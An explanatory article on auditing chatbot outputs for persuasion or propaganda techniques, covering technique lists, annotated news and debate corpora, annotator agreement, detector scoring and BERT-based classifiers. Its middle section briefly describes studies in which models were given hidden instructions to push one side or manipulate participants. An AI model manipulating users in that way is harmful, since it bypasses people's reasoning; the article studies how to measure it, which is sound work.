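# Auditing language model outputs with propaganda technique classifiers

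## What are propaganda techniques, and what is an audit for them?

A propaganda technique is a rhetorical device, such as name-calling or an appeal to fear, that a reader can point to in a text. Many recent papers call these persuasion techniques instead. Teachers and scholars have made lists of these devices since the 1930s. In 2019, computer scientists published a set of news articles in which professional annotators had marked eighteen of them, and researchers have since trained classifiers (programs that assign labels to text) to find the same devices. Some researchers now use these classifiers to audit language models, the systems behind chatbots. An audit for propaganda techniques counts how often the devices appear in what a model writes.

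### From seven devices to twenty-five

*How to Detect Propaganda* (Institute for Propaganda Analysis, 1937) gave American newspaper readers the best-known early list of propaganda techniques, which has seven entries. Name calling attaches a bad label to a person or idea, and glittering generalities attach "virtue words" such as freedom or progress. Transfer borrows the prestige of something people revere, such as a church or a flag. A testimonial is an endorsement. In plain folks, a politician or businessman poses as an ordinary person. Card-stacking covers omission, distortion and lies, and the band wagon is the claim that everybody has already joined.

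The article was unsigned. *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices* (Sproule, 2001) traced it to Clyde Miller, a journalist who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College and had written a version with six devices about a year earlier. Within a few years, an estimated one million schoolchildren were using the Institute's method. The columnist Max Lerner thought the method bred suspicion of every attempt to persuade, including attempts to alert Americans to the Nazi threat. Social scientists objected that the categories overlapped, which made them useless for counting.

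The later lists are meant for counting techniques. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, built theirs from Miller's seven devices, a handbook on argument with at least 24, and a Wikipedia page with 69. They kept only techniques that occur in journalism and that a reader can judge from the text alone, which left 18. Name-calling and bandwagon kept their names, testimonial became part of "appeal to authority", and plain folks dropped out. Card-stacking failed the second test because a reader cannot see what an article has left out. The Institute had already called it the hardest device to detect, partly for the same reason. Its absence from the list matters for audits because a chatbot answer can present only the favourable evidence, in calm prose, without using any of the listed techniques.

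The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later extended the list to 23. Its annotation guidelines, *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023), sort the techniques into six groups. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) applied a later version with 25 techniques to parliamentary debates and social media posts. The table shows all 25, with the two latest additions in italics.

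| Group | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | casting doubt; name-calling or labelling; smears (questioning the reputation); charges of hypocrisy; guilt by association |
| Justification | appeals to fear or prejudice, to popularity (the bandwagon), to authority and to values; flag-waving |
| Simplification | false dilemma or no choice; *false equivalence*; slippery slope (consequential oversimplification); causal oversimplification |
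| Distraction | whataboutism; straw man; *appeal to pity*; red herring |
| Call | appeal to time; slogans; conversation killer |
| Manipulative wording | loaded language; obfuscation; repetition; exaggeration or minimisation |

### Three devices and a marked example

Loaded language is the use of words with strong emotional force, positive or negative, to influence the reader. One example in Da San Martino and colleagues is "a lone lawmaker's childish shouting". Annotators mark the exact stretch of text that counts as an instance, called a span, and keep it short for loaded language. Under the 2023 guidelines, each extra word must add emotional force, so in "Russian invasion of Ukraine" the span stops after "invasion".

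An appeal to fear tries to win support for an idea by making people anxious about the alternative. Piskorski and colleagues give the example "If we don't bail out the big automakers, the US economy will collapse", with the conclusion that a bailout is necessary. The text must state or imply what the fear is meant to justify, so frightening words alone are not enough.

A false dilemma presents two options as the only ones when there are more, as in "Either we raise new taxes, or the roads will become unusable." The 2019 corpus calls it the black-and-white fallacy. Both lists also apply the label to claims that there is no choice at all, such as "There is no alternative to war." A sentence can use more than one technique. For example, "Either we go to war or we will perish" is both a false dilemma and an appeal to fear.

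Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their city should charge drivers to enter the centre, and the chatbot gives the following invented answer. The three devices are in bold.

> A congestion charge is a fee for driving into a busy area at peak times. Every weekday a **suffocating tide** of cars pours into the old town. If the council rejects the charge, **more children will end up in hospital with asthma**, so it should vote yes. **Either drivers pay, or the centre stays gridlocked for good.** Some shopkeepers fear that the charge would drive customers away. The council could exempt disabled drivers and give refunds to low-paid workers.

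"Suffocating tide" is loaded language, and "of cars" stays outside the span because it adds no force. The asthma clause is an appeal to fear, since the sentence then states what the fear supports. The fourth sentence is a false dilemma because the city could also try bus lanes or stricter parking rules.

The shopkeepers' sentence is harder to classify. It contains the word "fear" and mentions a bad consequence, so a strict reader could say that it implies an argument against the charge, but it reads more naturally as a report of an objection. Piskorski and colleagues tell annotators to leave doubtful cases unmarked, so this one would go unmarked, though a second annotator might not find it doubtful.

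### Technique, falsehood, intent and effect

The asthma claim may well be true. A doctor with good local data could write the same sentence as ordinary advice, and it would still fit the definition of an appeal to fear. A false statement, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", can contain no propaganda technique at all. Piskorski and colleagues therefore warn annotators not to confuse the task with fact-checking and forbid them to use outside knowledge to decide whether a passage contains a technique. Annotators with a background in journalism or fact-checking found this difficult and tended to start checking claims.

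*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses a person's capacity to reason. Deception is the special case that deliberately causes false beliefs, while rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the other person can weigh. Manipulation in this sense depends on intent, which the text may not reveal. If two chatbots produce the congestion answer word for word, but one has a hidden instruction to promote the charge, a classifier that receives only the text must give both answers the same labels. A few technique definitions do mention purpose (the 2019 entry for obfuscation refers to "deliberately unclear words"), but an annotator can only guess at the purpose from the wording.

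The presence of a technique does not show that any reader changed their mind. In experiments with 10,101 people and Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether manipulation succeeded. So when a classifier labels a text as loaded language, for example, the label is evidence only that the text resembles passages that annotators marked that way.

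"Propaganda" is an awkward word for a chatbot's answer because the following three definitions all require somebody with a purpose. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) uses a definition from the communication scholars Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell that begins with a "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions". The definition in the 1937 essay refers to expression "with reference to predetermined ends", and the one from Da San Martino and colleagues refers to "advancing a specific agenda".

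Sometimes the purpose behind a model's output is known. Jose and colleagues told their models to write propaganda, and in the DeepMind study, instructions hidden from participants gave the model a side to argue for. But when someone asks an ordinary question about a congestion charge, it is unclear whose agenda the answer would be advancing. The phrasing may only echo opinion columns in the model's training data. A company's training choices might tilt thousands of answers the same way, which could amount to an agenda, but showing this would take evidence about the company or about a consistent direction across many answers, not just a label on one sentence. Auditors can avoid some of this difficulty by using the term "persuasion technique", or by reporting the device itself, for example "appeals to fear in 8% of answers", and keeping the word "propaganda" for cases where the purpose is known.

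### The steps of an audit

The study by Jose and colleagues is a convenient example because it goes through every stage.

1. Choose the prompts. The researchers used a language model to reduce 1,000 news articles to short thesis statements, then combined these with two kinds of prompt, one that asked for propaganda and one that did not. A prompt that asks for propaganda tests what a model will do on request. To learn what it does unasked, an auditor needs ordinary questions.

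2. Collect the outputs, and record the exact model. Theirs were GPT-4o in its August 2024 version, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3. They requested the last of these under the name "mistral-small-latest", which pointed to a particular version at the time and could point to a different one later.

3. Split the outputs into units. They used sentences. This ruled out repetition as a technique to study, because the repeated phrases often sit in different sentences.

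4. Run a detector on each unit. They had trained six classifiers on the 2019 news corpus, one for each of six common techniques. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave a general language model instructions and a few examples, and had it look for eight manipulative cues.

5. Count. Akbulut and colleagues divided the number of responses with at least one cue by the number of all responses.

6. Compare with a baseline. Jose and colleagues set the model-written articles beside human-written ones. Akbulut and colleagues compared the same model with and without an explicit instruction to use manipulative cues.

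The choice of unit can greatly change the result. Three of the six sentences in the congestion answer contain a device, so the rate is 50% by sentence but 100% by response. The rate by response also tends to rise with length, because a longer answer has more chances to contain at least one device. Two audits that both report "the share of text with loaded language" may therefore have measured different things.

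Off-the-shelf detectors come with their own settings. GATE Cloud's *Multilingual Persuasion Technique Classifier*, a free public service, scores a document as a whole and returns a probability for each of the 23 techniques. An auditor who wants a count must choose a probability threshold. The service also ignores everything after roughly the first 256 words, so the count will miss an emotional appeal at the end of a long chatbot answer.

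The baseline also needs to be chosen with care. In the test set of Da San Martino and colleagues' 2019 news corpus, about 24% of sentences contain at least one technique. In the texts that Piskorski and colleagues annotated in 2026, the share is 50.0% for Bulgarian parliamentary debates, 46.3% for Polish ones and 58.7% for Russian Telegram posts. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the two teams used different lists of techniques and different annotators. Still, a model with techniques in 35% of its sentences would be above the news baseline but below the baselines from the debates and Telegram posts.

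Jose and colleagues checked the detector by having three experts label 200 of the Llama outputs and comparing their labels with the detector's. The researchers dropped "doubt", the technique of questioning someone's credibility, from the analysis because the experts and the detector agreed so poorly on it.

### How to score a detector

Such checks use a few standard measures, all of which compare a detector's output with a gold label, the human annotation treated as the correct answer. The table gives invented counts for a detector of loaded language on 1,000 sentences.

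| | Loaded language present | Loaded language absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the sentence | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Detector does not flag it | 30 | 820 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences contain a technique, and a detector flags 150 sentences, 70 of them correctly. The base rate is the share of all sentences that contain the technique, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that contain it, 70 out of 150, or 47%. Recall is the share of sentences containing it that the detector flags, 70 out of 100, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of sentences without it that the detector flags, 80 out of 900, or about 9%. An audit that reported the share of flagged sentences as the technique's rate would give 15% instead of 10%.

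Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both involve the 80 wrong flags, but precision is a share of all flags, while the false positive rate is a share of all clean sentences. This detector wrongly flags only one clean sentence in eleven, yet more than half of its flags are wrong because clean sentences far outnumber those that use the technique. For the same reason, precision falls when the technique becomes rarer, even if the detector doesn't change.

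F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The detector in the table has an F1 of 0.56. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector must do well on both to get a high F1. Researchers prefer F1 to accuracy, which can mislead when a technique is rare. The detector in the table classifies about 89% of the sentences correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify about 90% correctly.

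A system can get an F1 of about 39 out of 100 on Da San Martino and colleagues' test without being able to tell which sentences contain propaganda techniques. They scored a dummy system that flags every sentence as containing some technique. Its recall is 100% and its precision equals the base rate, 23.92%, so its F1 is 38.61.

A classifier can have reasonable recall even when most of its flags are wrong. In *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, Jose and Greenstadt (2024) asked GPT-3.5, by then an older OpenAI model, to find exaggeration and minimisation in news articles. With one example in the prompt, it reached a recall of 0.52 and a precision of 0.06, for an F1 of 0.11. It found about half of the instances, but 94 of every 100 flags were wrong according to the annotators' labels. Precision measured this way is only as reliable as the labels, and Jose and Greenstadt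 raise the possibility that the annotators missed some instances that the model flagged correctly.

When the task is to find exact spans, a detector can also be partly right. Da San Martino and colleagues give credit for each overlapping character if both spans have the same technique label. Suppose the detector marks "suffocating tide of cars" where the gold span is "suffocating tide". The 16-character overlap divided by the 24 characters of the detector's span gives 0.67 towards precision, and divided by the 16 characters of the gold span it gives 1 towards recall. Precision is the average over all the detector's spans, and recall is the average over all the gold spans.

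Annotator agreement measures how far independent people give the same labels, with a correction for chance. The correction makes a large difference. Say two annotators each mark 10 sentences out of 100 as loaded, and 5 of these are the same. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither marked, which is 90% of the sentences. But two people who each marked 10 sentences at random would be expected to agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two annotators, takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

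kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of annotators. Gamma is for tasks in which annotators mark where each span begins and ends and also label it, and the spans can overlap. Da San Martino and colleagues chose gamma for the 2019 news corpus but cautioned that it is a pessimistic measure.

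## How were the training corpora labelled, and how often did annotators agree?

Some early training data for propaganda detectors was labelled according to who published it. QProp, a large 2019 corpus of news articles, counts an article as propaganda if it comes from an outlet that media raters consider propagandistic, and counts every other article as clean. Researchers can build such a corpus quickly because nobody has to read the articles. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov (2019), in *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection*, object that this method inevitably introduces noise, because propagandistic outlets sometimes publish neutral reports to gain credibility and respected outlets sometimes promote an agenda.

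Inherited labels are also too coarse for an audit of techniques. Even in an article correctly labelled as propaganda, most sentences may contain no technique, and a classifier trained on whole articles may learn an outlet's usual topics or house style instead of its rhetoric. Training a detector of fear appeals requires people to read articles and mark where the appeals are.

### Making the Propaganda Techniques Corpus

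The 2019 news corpus from Da San Martino and colleagues, usually called the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, was the first to mark individual techniques in this way. It contains 451 articles from 48 outlets.

The researchers considered using crowd workers, members of the public paid to do small online tasks, but instead hired A Data Pro, a company that annotates text professionally. In preliminary experiments, the average annotator could not set personal views aside and was unlikely to call a text propaganda if it expressed ideas they shared. Learning eighteen definitions also takes too long for crowd work. A Data Pro's annotators had a flowchart that first separated faulty reasoning from emotional appeals. The instructions told them to mark as little text as possible and to set their own emotions aside.

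In a trial, four annotators marked the same six articles independently and agreed poorly, so the researchers added a second stage. They set up two teams, each with two annotators and a "consolidator", and gave each team about 220 articles. The two annotators first marked each article separately, then discussed every instance with the consolidator and settled on a final version. The work took 395 hours, or about 53 minutes per article, and produced 7,485 marked instances.

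### Agreement before and after discussion

The researchers measured agreement with gamma, which Yann Mathet and colleagues introduced in 2015. A program first finds the way of pairing one annotator's spans with the other's that gives the lowest total disagreement score. Slightly different boundaries add a little to the score, a different label also adds to it, and an unpaired span adds a fixed penalty. In the congestion answer, for example, pairing "suffocating tide" with "suffocating tide of cars" would add little. If only one annotator marked the false dilemma, that span would add the fixed penalty.

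The program then repeats the calculation with randomly rearranged annotations to find the disagreement expected by chance. Gamma is 1 minus the ratio of the actual disagreement to the chance disagreement, so a gamma of 0.30 means that the annotators' differences were 70% as large as chance would produce. Gamma can be read like kappa.

| Comparison | Spans only | Spans and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators 1 and 2, before discussion | 0.30 | 0.24 |
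| Annotators 3 and 4, before discussion | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Annotator 1 and the final version | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Annotator 2 and the final version | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Annotator 3 and the final version | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Annotator 4 and the final version | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The first two rows show the agreement between trained annotators who worked alone. Taking the labels into account lowers gamma by only 0.06 in each team, so two annotators who marked the same passage usually chose the same technique. Da San Martino and colleagues conclude that most disagreements arose because one annotator had missed an instance.

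The figures in the other four rows compare each annotator with a final version that the same annotator helped to write, which accounts for some of the rise in agreement. They also differ within each team. The second team's final version, for instance, is much closer to annotator 3's work than to annotator 4's. Comparing both teams' final versions of the same articles would be a stricter test, but the teams worked on different articles, so it is unknown how closely a second team would reproduce the gold labels.

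### When is a detector's extra flag false?

In the first stage, 11,122 instances were spotted by only one of the two annotators. The consolidation meetings kept 5,921 of these, or 53%. The share kept ranged from 70% for annotator 1 to 31% for annotator 4.

Taken at face value, these counts mean that about 79% of the 7,485 final instances were found by only one annotator, while both found the other 1,564. If two trained annotators so often miss what the other finds, they probably both miss some instances too.

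The number of real instances that both annotators missed can be roughly estimated. If each annotator has the same chance *p* of noticing a real instance, independently of the other, the ratio of instances noticed by exactly one annotator to instances noticed by both is 2(1 − *p*)/*p*. Setting this equal to 5,921/1,564 gives a *p* of about 0.35, so both annotators would miss (1 − *p*)², or about 43%, of real instances.

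The assumptions are crude. Some instances are more obvious than others, which would make the true share of missed instances higher than estimated. The share would be lower if the teams accepted some doubtful marks or counted two spans with different boundaries as separate finds. But even if it were half the estimate, the gold labels would lack about a fifth of the real instances. If a detector found one of these, its find would be counted as a false positive. Jose and Greenstadt raised this possibility when GPT-3.5 flagged far more exaggeration than the annotators had.

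The teams threw out 5,201 instances that a trained professional had marked, so a human annotator scored like a detector would also have many "false" flags. Some of these marks were surely mistakes, but others may have been borderline passages on which the consolidator took the stricter view. Precision counts both kinds as errors. To separate a detector's real errors from the annotators' omissions, someone has to reread the disputed passages, preferably without knowing whether a person or a program marked them.

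### Many loaded words, few straw men

The corpus contains far more examples of some techniques than of others:

| Technique | Instances | Share of all instances | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 2,547 | 34% | 24 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 367 | 4.9% | 94 |
| False dilemma (black-and-white fallacy) | 134 | 1.8% | 98 |
| Straw man | 15 | 0.2% | 79 |

Loaded language and name-calling together make up 51% of the instances, so a detector can have a respectable overall score even if it rarely finds a false dilemma. Performance on straw men is hard even to measure. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov enlarged the corpus slightly for a contest in 2019, in which teams compared their systems on a development set before the final test. That set contained two straw men, so recall on them could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

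The sources are uneven too. The researchers chose outlets using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, so outlet labels determined which articles entered the corpus, though not how they were finally annotated. Thirteen outlets rated as propagandistic supplied 372 of the 451 articles (82.5%). One, Freedom Outpost, supplied 133, and the three largest together supplied more than half of the corpus. Articles from the thirteen outlets are also longer, so they contain about 88% of the words.

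The range of subjects is correspondingly narrow, and many of the published examples concern Donald Trump, the Mueller investigation or quarrels within the Catholic Church. The sample appeal to fear is a prediction of a winter of "persecution of the faithful by their own shepherds". A detector trained on this material learns to recognise fear appeals as they appear in partisan writing of the late 2010s, and may also treat certain names and topics as signs of a technique. Only 79 articles come from other outlets, so the detector is trained on comparatively little ordinary reporting.

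### What later corpora changed

*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) extended the corpus to 536 articles and 8,981 instances. SemEval is a series of contests in which research teams test their systems on the same data. The organisers reduced the eighteen techniques to fourteen to avoid very small categories. For example, they merged straw man, red herring and whataboutism into one category, so a detector trained on these labels cannot count straw men separately. At least three experts who had not taken part in the original annotation rechecked all 90 new test articles, which could recover some missed instances. The reported average gamma of 0.6 again compares individual annotators with the final labels.

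SemEval-2023 Task 3 used 23 techniques and nine languages. *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation* (Stefanovitch and Piskorski, 2023) describes how about 40 people annotated roughly 1,600 articles in six of those languages: English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian. The organisers chose a balanced mix of mainstream and "alternative" media, so the sources were less skewed than those of the 2019 corpus. Annotators read a 60-page guide, took an online multiple-choice course and practised on sample articles. At least two people then marked each article, producing about 37,000 spans.

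The contest asked systems to name the techniques in each paragraph, without locating them. Paragraph labels avoid disputes about where a span begins and ends, but they can hide disagreement. If one annotator marks loaded language only in a paragraph's first sentence and another only in its last, their paragraph labels are identical.

Before any correction, Krippendorff's alpha for the SemEval-2023 annotations was 0.342, well below the recommended minimum of 0.667. It was 0.415 for the stronger group of annotators and 0.250 for the weaker one. Two people who later became curators, whose job was to settle disagreements, reached 0.588 when they annotated the same articles, so even experienced people working from detailed definitions fell short of the minimum. Alpha and gamma work differently, so these figures can't be used to tell whether the annotators agreed better than those of 2019.

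The curators corrected the data in two rounds, first article by article and then across the whole corpus, where they looked for similar phrases with conflicting labels. For example, annotators had marked words for "fascist" or "fascists" as loaded language in Italian, name-calling in Polish and repetition in Russian.

To check the result, Stefanovitch and Piskorski used a program to pair marked passages with similar meanings, even in different languages, and measured how often their labels matched. After the second round, the labels matched in 57% of pairs, barely more than before it. Without loaded language and name-calling, the figure was 35%. These figures probably understate the corpus's consistency, because the program often paired passages that had little in common. The researchers inspected 502 pairs with apparently conflicting labels and judged 237 of them unrelated. The other 265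 were close enough in meaning for the conflict to be worth a curator's attention.

The imbalance between techniques persisted in the SemEval-2023 training data. Loaded language accounts for 22% of the instances, appeals to fear for 5% and false dilemmas for 2%, according to *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024).

Other corpora use sources other than news. Moral, Marco and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of DIPROMATS 2023*, presented a contest on posts by diplomats and government bodies. DIPROMATS 2024's *Task 1 Data* describes a collection of 12,012 English and 9,591 Spanish tweets posted by authorities of China, Russia, the United States and the European Union from January 2020 to March 2021. Modzelewski, Golik and Wierzbicki (2024) explain in *Bilingual Propaganda Detection in Diplomats’ Tweets Using Language Models and Linguistic Features*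 that the labels apply to whole tweets and that about 23% of the English training tweets contain propaganda.

The 2024 contest used seven technique categories. One covers "undiplomatic assertiveness", which is relevant to embassy statements but hardly to chatbot outputs. False dilemma has no category of its own, so a detector trained only on these labels could not label text as a false dilemma.

*SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) expanded the list to 25 techniques and applied it to parliamentary debates in Bulgarian, Croatian, Polish and Slovene, and to Russian texts. Each paragraph of its 206 test documents is labelled. The 2026 corpus from Piskorski and colleagues overlaps with this material and adds exact spans and sentence labels for Bulgarian, Polish and Russian. It contains 7,412 instances of the techniques in 222 documents, ranging from 1,110 of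 loaded language to 74 of false equivalence.

In both projects, two annotators marked each document and a curator checked and corrected the result. Neither account of the annotation process includes an agreement figure, so an auditor cannot tell how much disagreement the curators had to resolve. The 2026 paper describes which techniques annotators found hardest. To recognise a straw man in a long debate, a reader has to remember what the opponent said earlier. Obfuscation is hard to spot because the reader has to notice a lack of clarity. Whataboutism and red herrings are easy to overlook when a debate has already moved between several subjects. An annotator or detector given only one sentence may be unable to identify these techniques.

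### Error or a different reading?

Stefanovitch and Piskorski attribute most of the disagreement in their project to annotators not following the definitions. Some took the category name "simplification" literally and marked any passage that seemed too simple, although the guide asked them to look for particular patterns of reasoning. Others left appeals to authority unmarked when they did not personally regard the source as an authority. Both are errors that better training can reduce, as is the fact-checking habit of annotators from journalism.

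False dilemmas fit this explanation. The researchers measured how often two annotators who had marked almost the same passage gave it different labels. The rate was 40% for false dilemmas, compared with 9% for appeals to fear and 4% for loaded language. Among the half of the annotators who agreed most with their colleagues, the rate for false dilemmas fell to 15%, so people can evidently learn to apply the label more consistently. But this measure leaves out passages that only one annotator marked, which were the main problem in 2019, so the 4% for loaded language doesn't mean that annotators found the same loaded words.

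Some of the disagreement about loaded language seems to come from differences between readers. Stefanovitch and Piskorski noticed that people from different cultures perceived the force of certain expressions differently, which affected whether they marked them. In the earlier trial with crowd workers, people were also less likely to see propaganda in views they shared. A detailed definition cannot fully remove this disagreement, because loaded language is defined by its emotional force, and a word that sounds harsh to one reader may sound merely accurate to another.

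Some project management practices can also hide real disagreement between annotators. The SemEval-2023 organisers used agreement scores to remove low-performing annotators. That is sensible if those people were careless, but it also removes careful annotators who read the text differently. Consolidation meetings hide disagreement too, because the final label doesn't record whether both annotators accepted it at once or one gave way.

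Annotators disagree more when they have to judge the writer's intent. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of labels on English tweets from the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Cohen's kappa was 0.594 for technique labels but only 0.309 for intent labels. One tweet, for example, received three votes for "delegitimise" and two each for "shift blame" and "distort reality".

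The researchers, who designed the intent scheme themselves, argue that agreement on it was low because several intents were often plausible at once. The technique labels may also have had an advantage, because they came from an earlier project in which people checked labels suggested by a language model, a method that tends to raise agreement. Still, the researchers' explanation is plausible, because a short tweet often gives little evidence of why somebody wrote it.

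Missed instances and differences in interpretation need different remedies. An extra annotator can find a false dilemma that two colleagues overlooked. But if three attentive people disagree about whether "suffocating tide" is loaded or just vivid, a majority vote only decides whose threshold the detector will learn. An auditor could instead keep each person's labels and report the range. If one reader found loaded language in 8% of answers and another in 14%, a detector's figure of 11% would fall between the two readers' figures, and a small difference between two chatbots could depend on which reader supplied the labels.

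## How do the classifiers work, and how accurate are they on news?

A propaganda classifier may label a whole article, label each sentence, or mark the exact spans that contain propaganda techniques and name each technique. Scores fall steeply from the first task to the last. Some article classifiers look almost perfect, but the best system that Da San Martino and colleagues trained on the 2019 news corpus had an F1 of about 23 out of 100 at finding the spans and naming their techniques.

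### From whole articles to exact spans

The simplest task is to label a whole article as propaganda or not. Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026), in *Unmasking Propaganda*, cite a system with an F1 of 97.76 on QProp. QProp labels each article according to the outlet that published it, so that score is weak evidence that the system recognises rhetoric.

In a more informative version of the task, the classifier identifies which techniques appear anywhere in the article. It does not have to locate them, so it can get credit for "loaded language" even if it reacted to a harmless phrase and missed the loaded one. This is easier with long articles, because they are more likely to contain at least one loaded word.

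The 2019 version of sentence classification narrows the search by predicting whether each sentence contains at least one of the eighteen techniques. A perfect classifier would flag three of the six sentences in the chatbot's answer about the congestion charge.

A span detector must also find where each instance starts and ends and label it with one of eighteen techniques. Most of the text is irrelevant to this task, since the marked spans cover at most about 14% of the characters in the 2019 corpus.

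Some contests split this task into two separate tasks, finding the spans that contain a technique and naming the technique in spans that the organisers supply. Naming the technique in a supplied span is much easier than the full task, because the span is already certain to contain one.

### Scoring a partly correct span

A short formula gives the 2019 measure's partial credit for overlap. For a detector's span *s* and a gold span *t*, the credit is

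C(s, t, h) = (characters that s and t share) / h, if both have the same technique label

C(s, t, h) = 0, if the labels differ

Precision divides by the length of the detector's span, and recall by the length of the gold span:

P = (1 / |S|) × Σ C(s, t, |s|)

R = (1 / |T|) × Σ C(s, t, |t|)

Here |S| is the number of spans the detector marked, |T| is the number of gold spans, and |s| and |t| are span lengths in characters. Each sum runs over every pair of detected and gold spans.

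Take the invented sentence "We must reject this reckless scheme before it bankrupts every family in town." Suppose the gold labels are "reckless" as loaded language (8 characters) and "bankrupts every family in town" as an appeal to fear (30 characters). A detector marks three spans:

| Detector's span | Detector's label | Credit towards precision | Credit towards recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| reckless scheme | loaded language | 8/15 = 0.53 | 8/8 = 1 |
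| every family | appeal to fear | 12/12 = 1 | 12/30 = 0.40 |
| bankrupts | loaded language | 0 (wrong label) | 0 (wrong label) |

Precision is (0.53 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.51, recall is (1 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.70, and F1 is 0.59. Of the three predictions, only "bankrupts" has the wrong label. If scoring ignored the labels, it would add 1 to the numerator of precision and 9/30 to the numerator of recall, and F1 would rise to 0.85.

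The measure gives "every family" full credit towards precision because the phrase lies inside the gold span, although nobody would recognise an appeal to fear from those two words alone. An auditor who wants to quote the detected phrases as evidence will therefore need to read them first.

### How a fine-tuned classifier reads a sentence

Da San Martino and colleagues built their 2019 systems on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT had already learned general patterns of English from a large amount of text. The researchers added small output layers and trained the result on 14,857 labelled sentences. The classifier handles a new sentence as follows:

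1. It splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a marker at the start to represent the sentence as a whole.
2. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then adjusts these numbers repeatedly in the light of the other tokens. "Bankrupts" therefore gets different numbers in a warning about a reckless scheme than in a lawyer's definition.
3. For each token, an output layer computes nineteen scores, one for each technique and one for "none". Another layer uses the marker's numbers to score the sentence as propaganda or not.
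4. The highest score decides the label. Neighbouring tokens with the same label form a span.

During training, a program compares these outputs with the gold labels and changes the network's internal settings to reduce the errors. The classifier learns the definitions along with the annotators' habits, including any tendency to overlook certain passages. The annotators could mark the same words as both a false dilemma and an appeal to fear, but this detector could not, because it allows only one technique per token.

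A sentence classifier and a word classifier can contradict each other, for example when the first labels a sentence free of propaganda and the second marks a phrase in it. The researchers' multi-granularity network addresses this by converting the sentence output into a single number, called a gate, and multiplying the word-level scores by it. If the gate is zero, the word-level scores become zero and the network marks nothing in that sentence.

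The researchers tried two kinds of gate. A ReLU gate turns every negative value into zero, so it completely removes the word-level scores for sentences that seem to contain no technique. A sigmoid gate always gives a number between 0 and 1, so it weakens the scores without removing them. During training, the word-level layer learns nothing from a sentence whose gate is zero, so it can learn mainly from sentences that might contain a technique.

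The table shows the F1 scores on the test articles, out of 100:

| System | Sentences | Spans, any name | Spans with the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy that flags every sentence | 38.61 | – | – |
| BERT without a gate | 57.74 | 37.90 | 21.39 |
| Network with ReLU gate | 60.98 | 38.28 | 21.82 |
| Network with sigmoid gate | 60.71 | 38.98 | 22.58 |

Most of the performance comes from BERT, and the gate adds one to three points. On sentences, the ReLU version finds more real cases than plain BERT (recall rises from 53% to 62%) but is slightly less precise. On the full task, the sigmoid version has a precision of 24% and a recall of 21%, even with partial credit. These are first attempts from 2019, and the test articles came from the same collection of outlets as the training articles, which should have raised the scores.

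### Finding and naming in SemEval-2020

Teams in a 2019 contest had to find propaganda spans and name the technique used in each, all in one step, and the best system had an F1 of 24.88. The organisers therefore separated the two steps in SemEval-2020 Task 11. Da San Martino and colleagues report that 44 teams submitted results for the 2020 task.

The team Hitachi came first at finding spans, with an F1 of 51.55 (precision 56.54, recall 47.37). It combined several language models and trained them on sentence labels and technique names as well as span boundaries. The team ApplicaAI came first at naming the technique in supplied spans, with an F1 of 62.07. It used its system to label additional text, then retrained the system on those labels together with the human ones. The organisers later found a bug in the scoring software. The scores given here are from before the correction, which the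 organisers say did not significantly change the ranking.

A complete detector would make both kinds of error, so neither figure measures its accuracy. Multiplying the two scores gives a crude estimate of 0.32, but the real result could be lower. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) evaluated two of the contest's leading systems on the full task. Hitachi's system averaged 0.09 and another team's, aschern, averaged 0.17, though on a different overlap measure.

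The contest also showed that a system can score well on one set of articles and much worse on another. The team syrapropa ranked first at span-finding on the development set, which teams could use to tune their systems, with an F1 of 53.40. On the 90 new test articles, its F1 fell to 36.20 and it finished 25th. The organisers suspect overfitting, meaning that the system adapted to details of particular articles that do not recur elsewhere. An auditor who tunes a detector to perform well on a handful of chatbot answers runs the same risk.

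### Why published scores are hard to compare

Creanga and colleagues report a new best result on SemEval-2020's naming task, but their score can't be compared with the contest winner's because they changed the task. Their models read a whole article and listed the techniques in it, while the winner, ApplicaAI's system, named the technique in each span it was given. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored an F1 of 63.62 on the changed task, and ApplicaAI's system scored 62 on the original.

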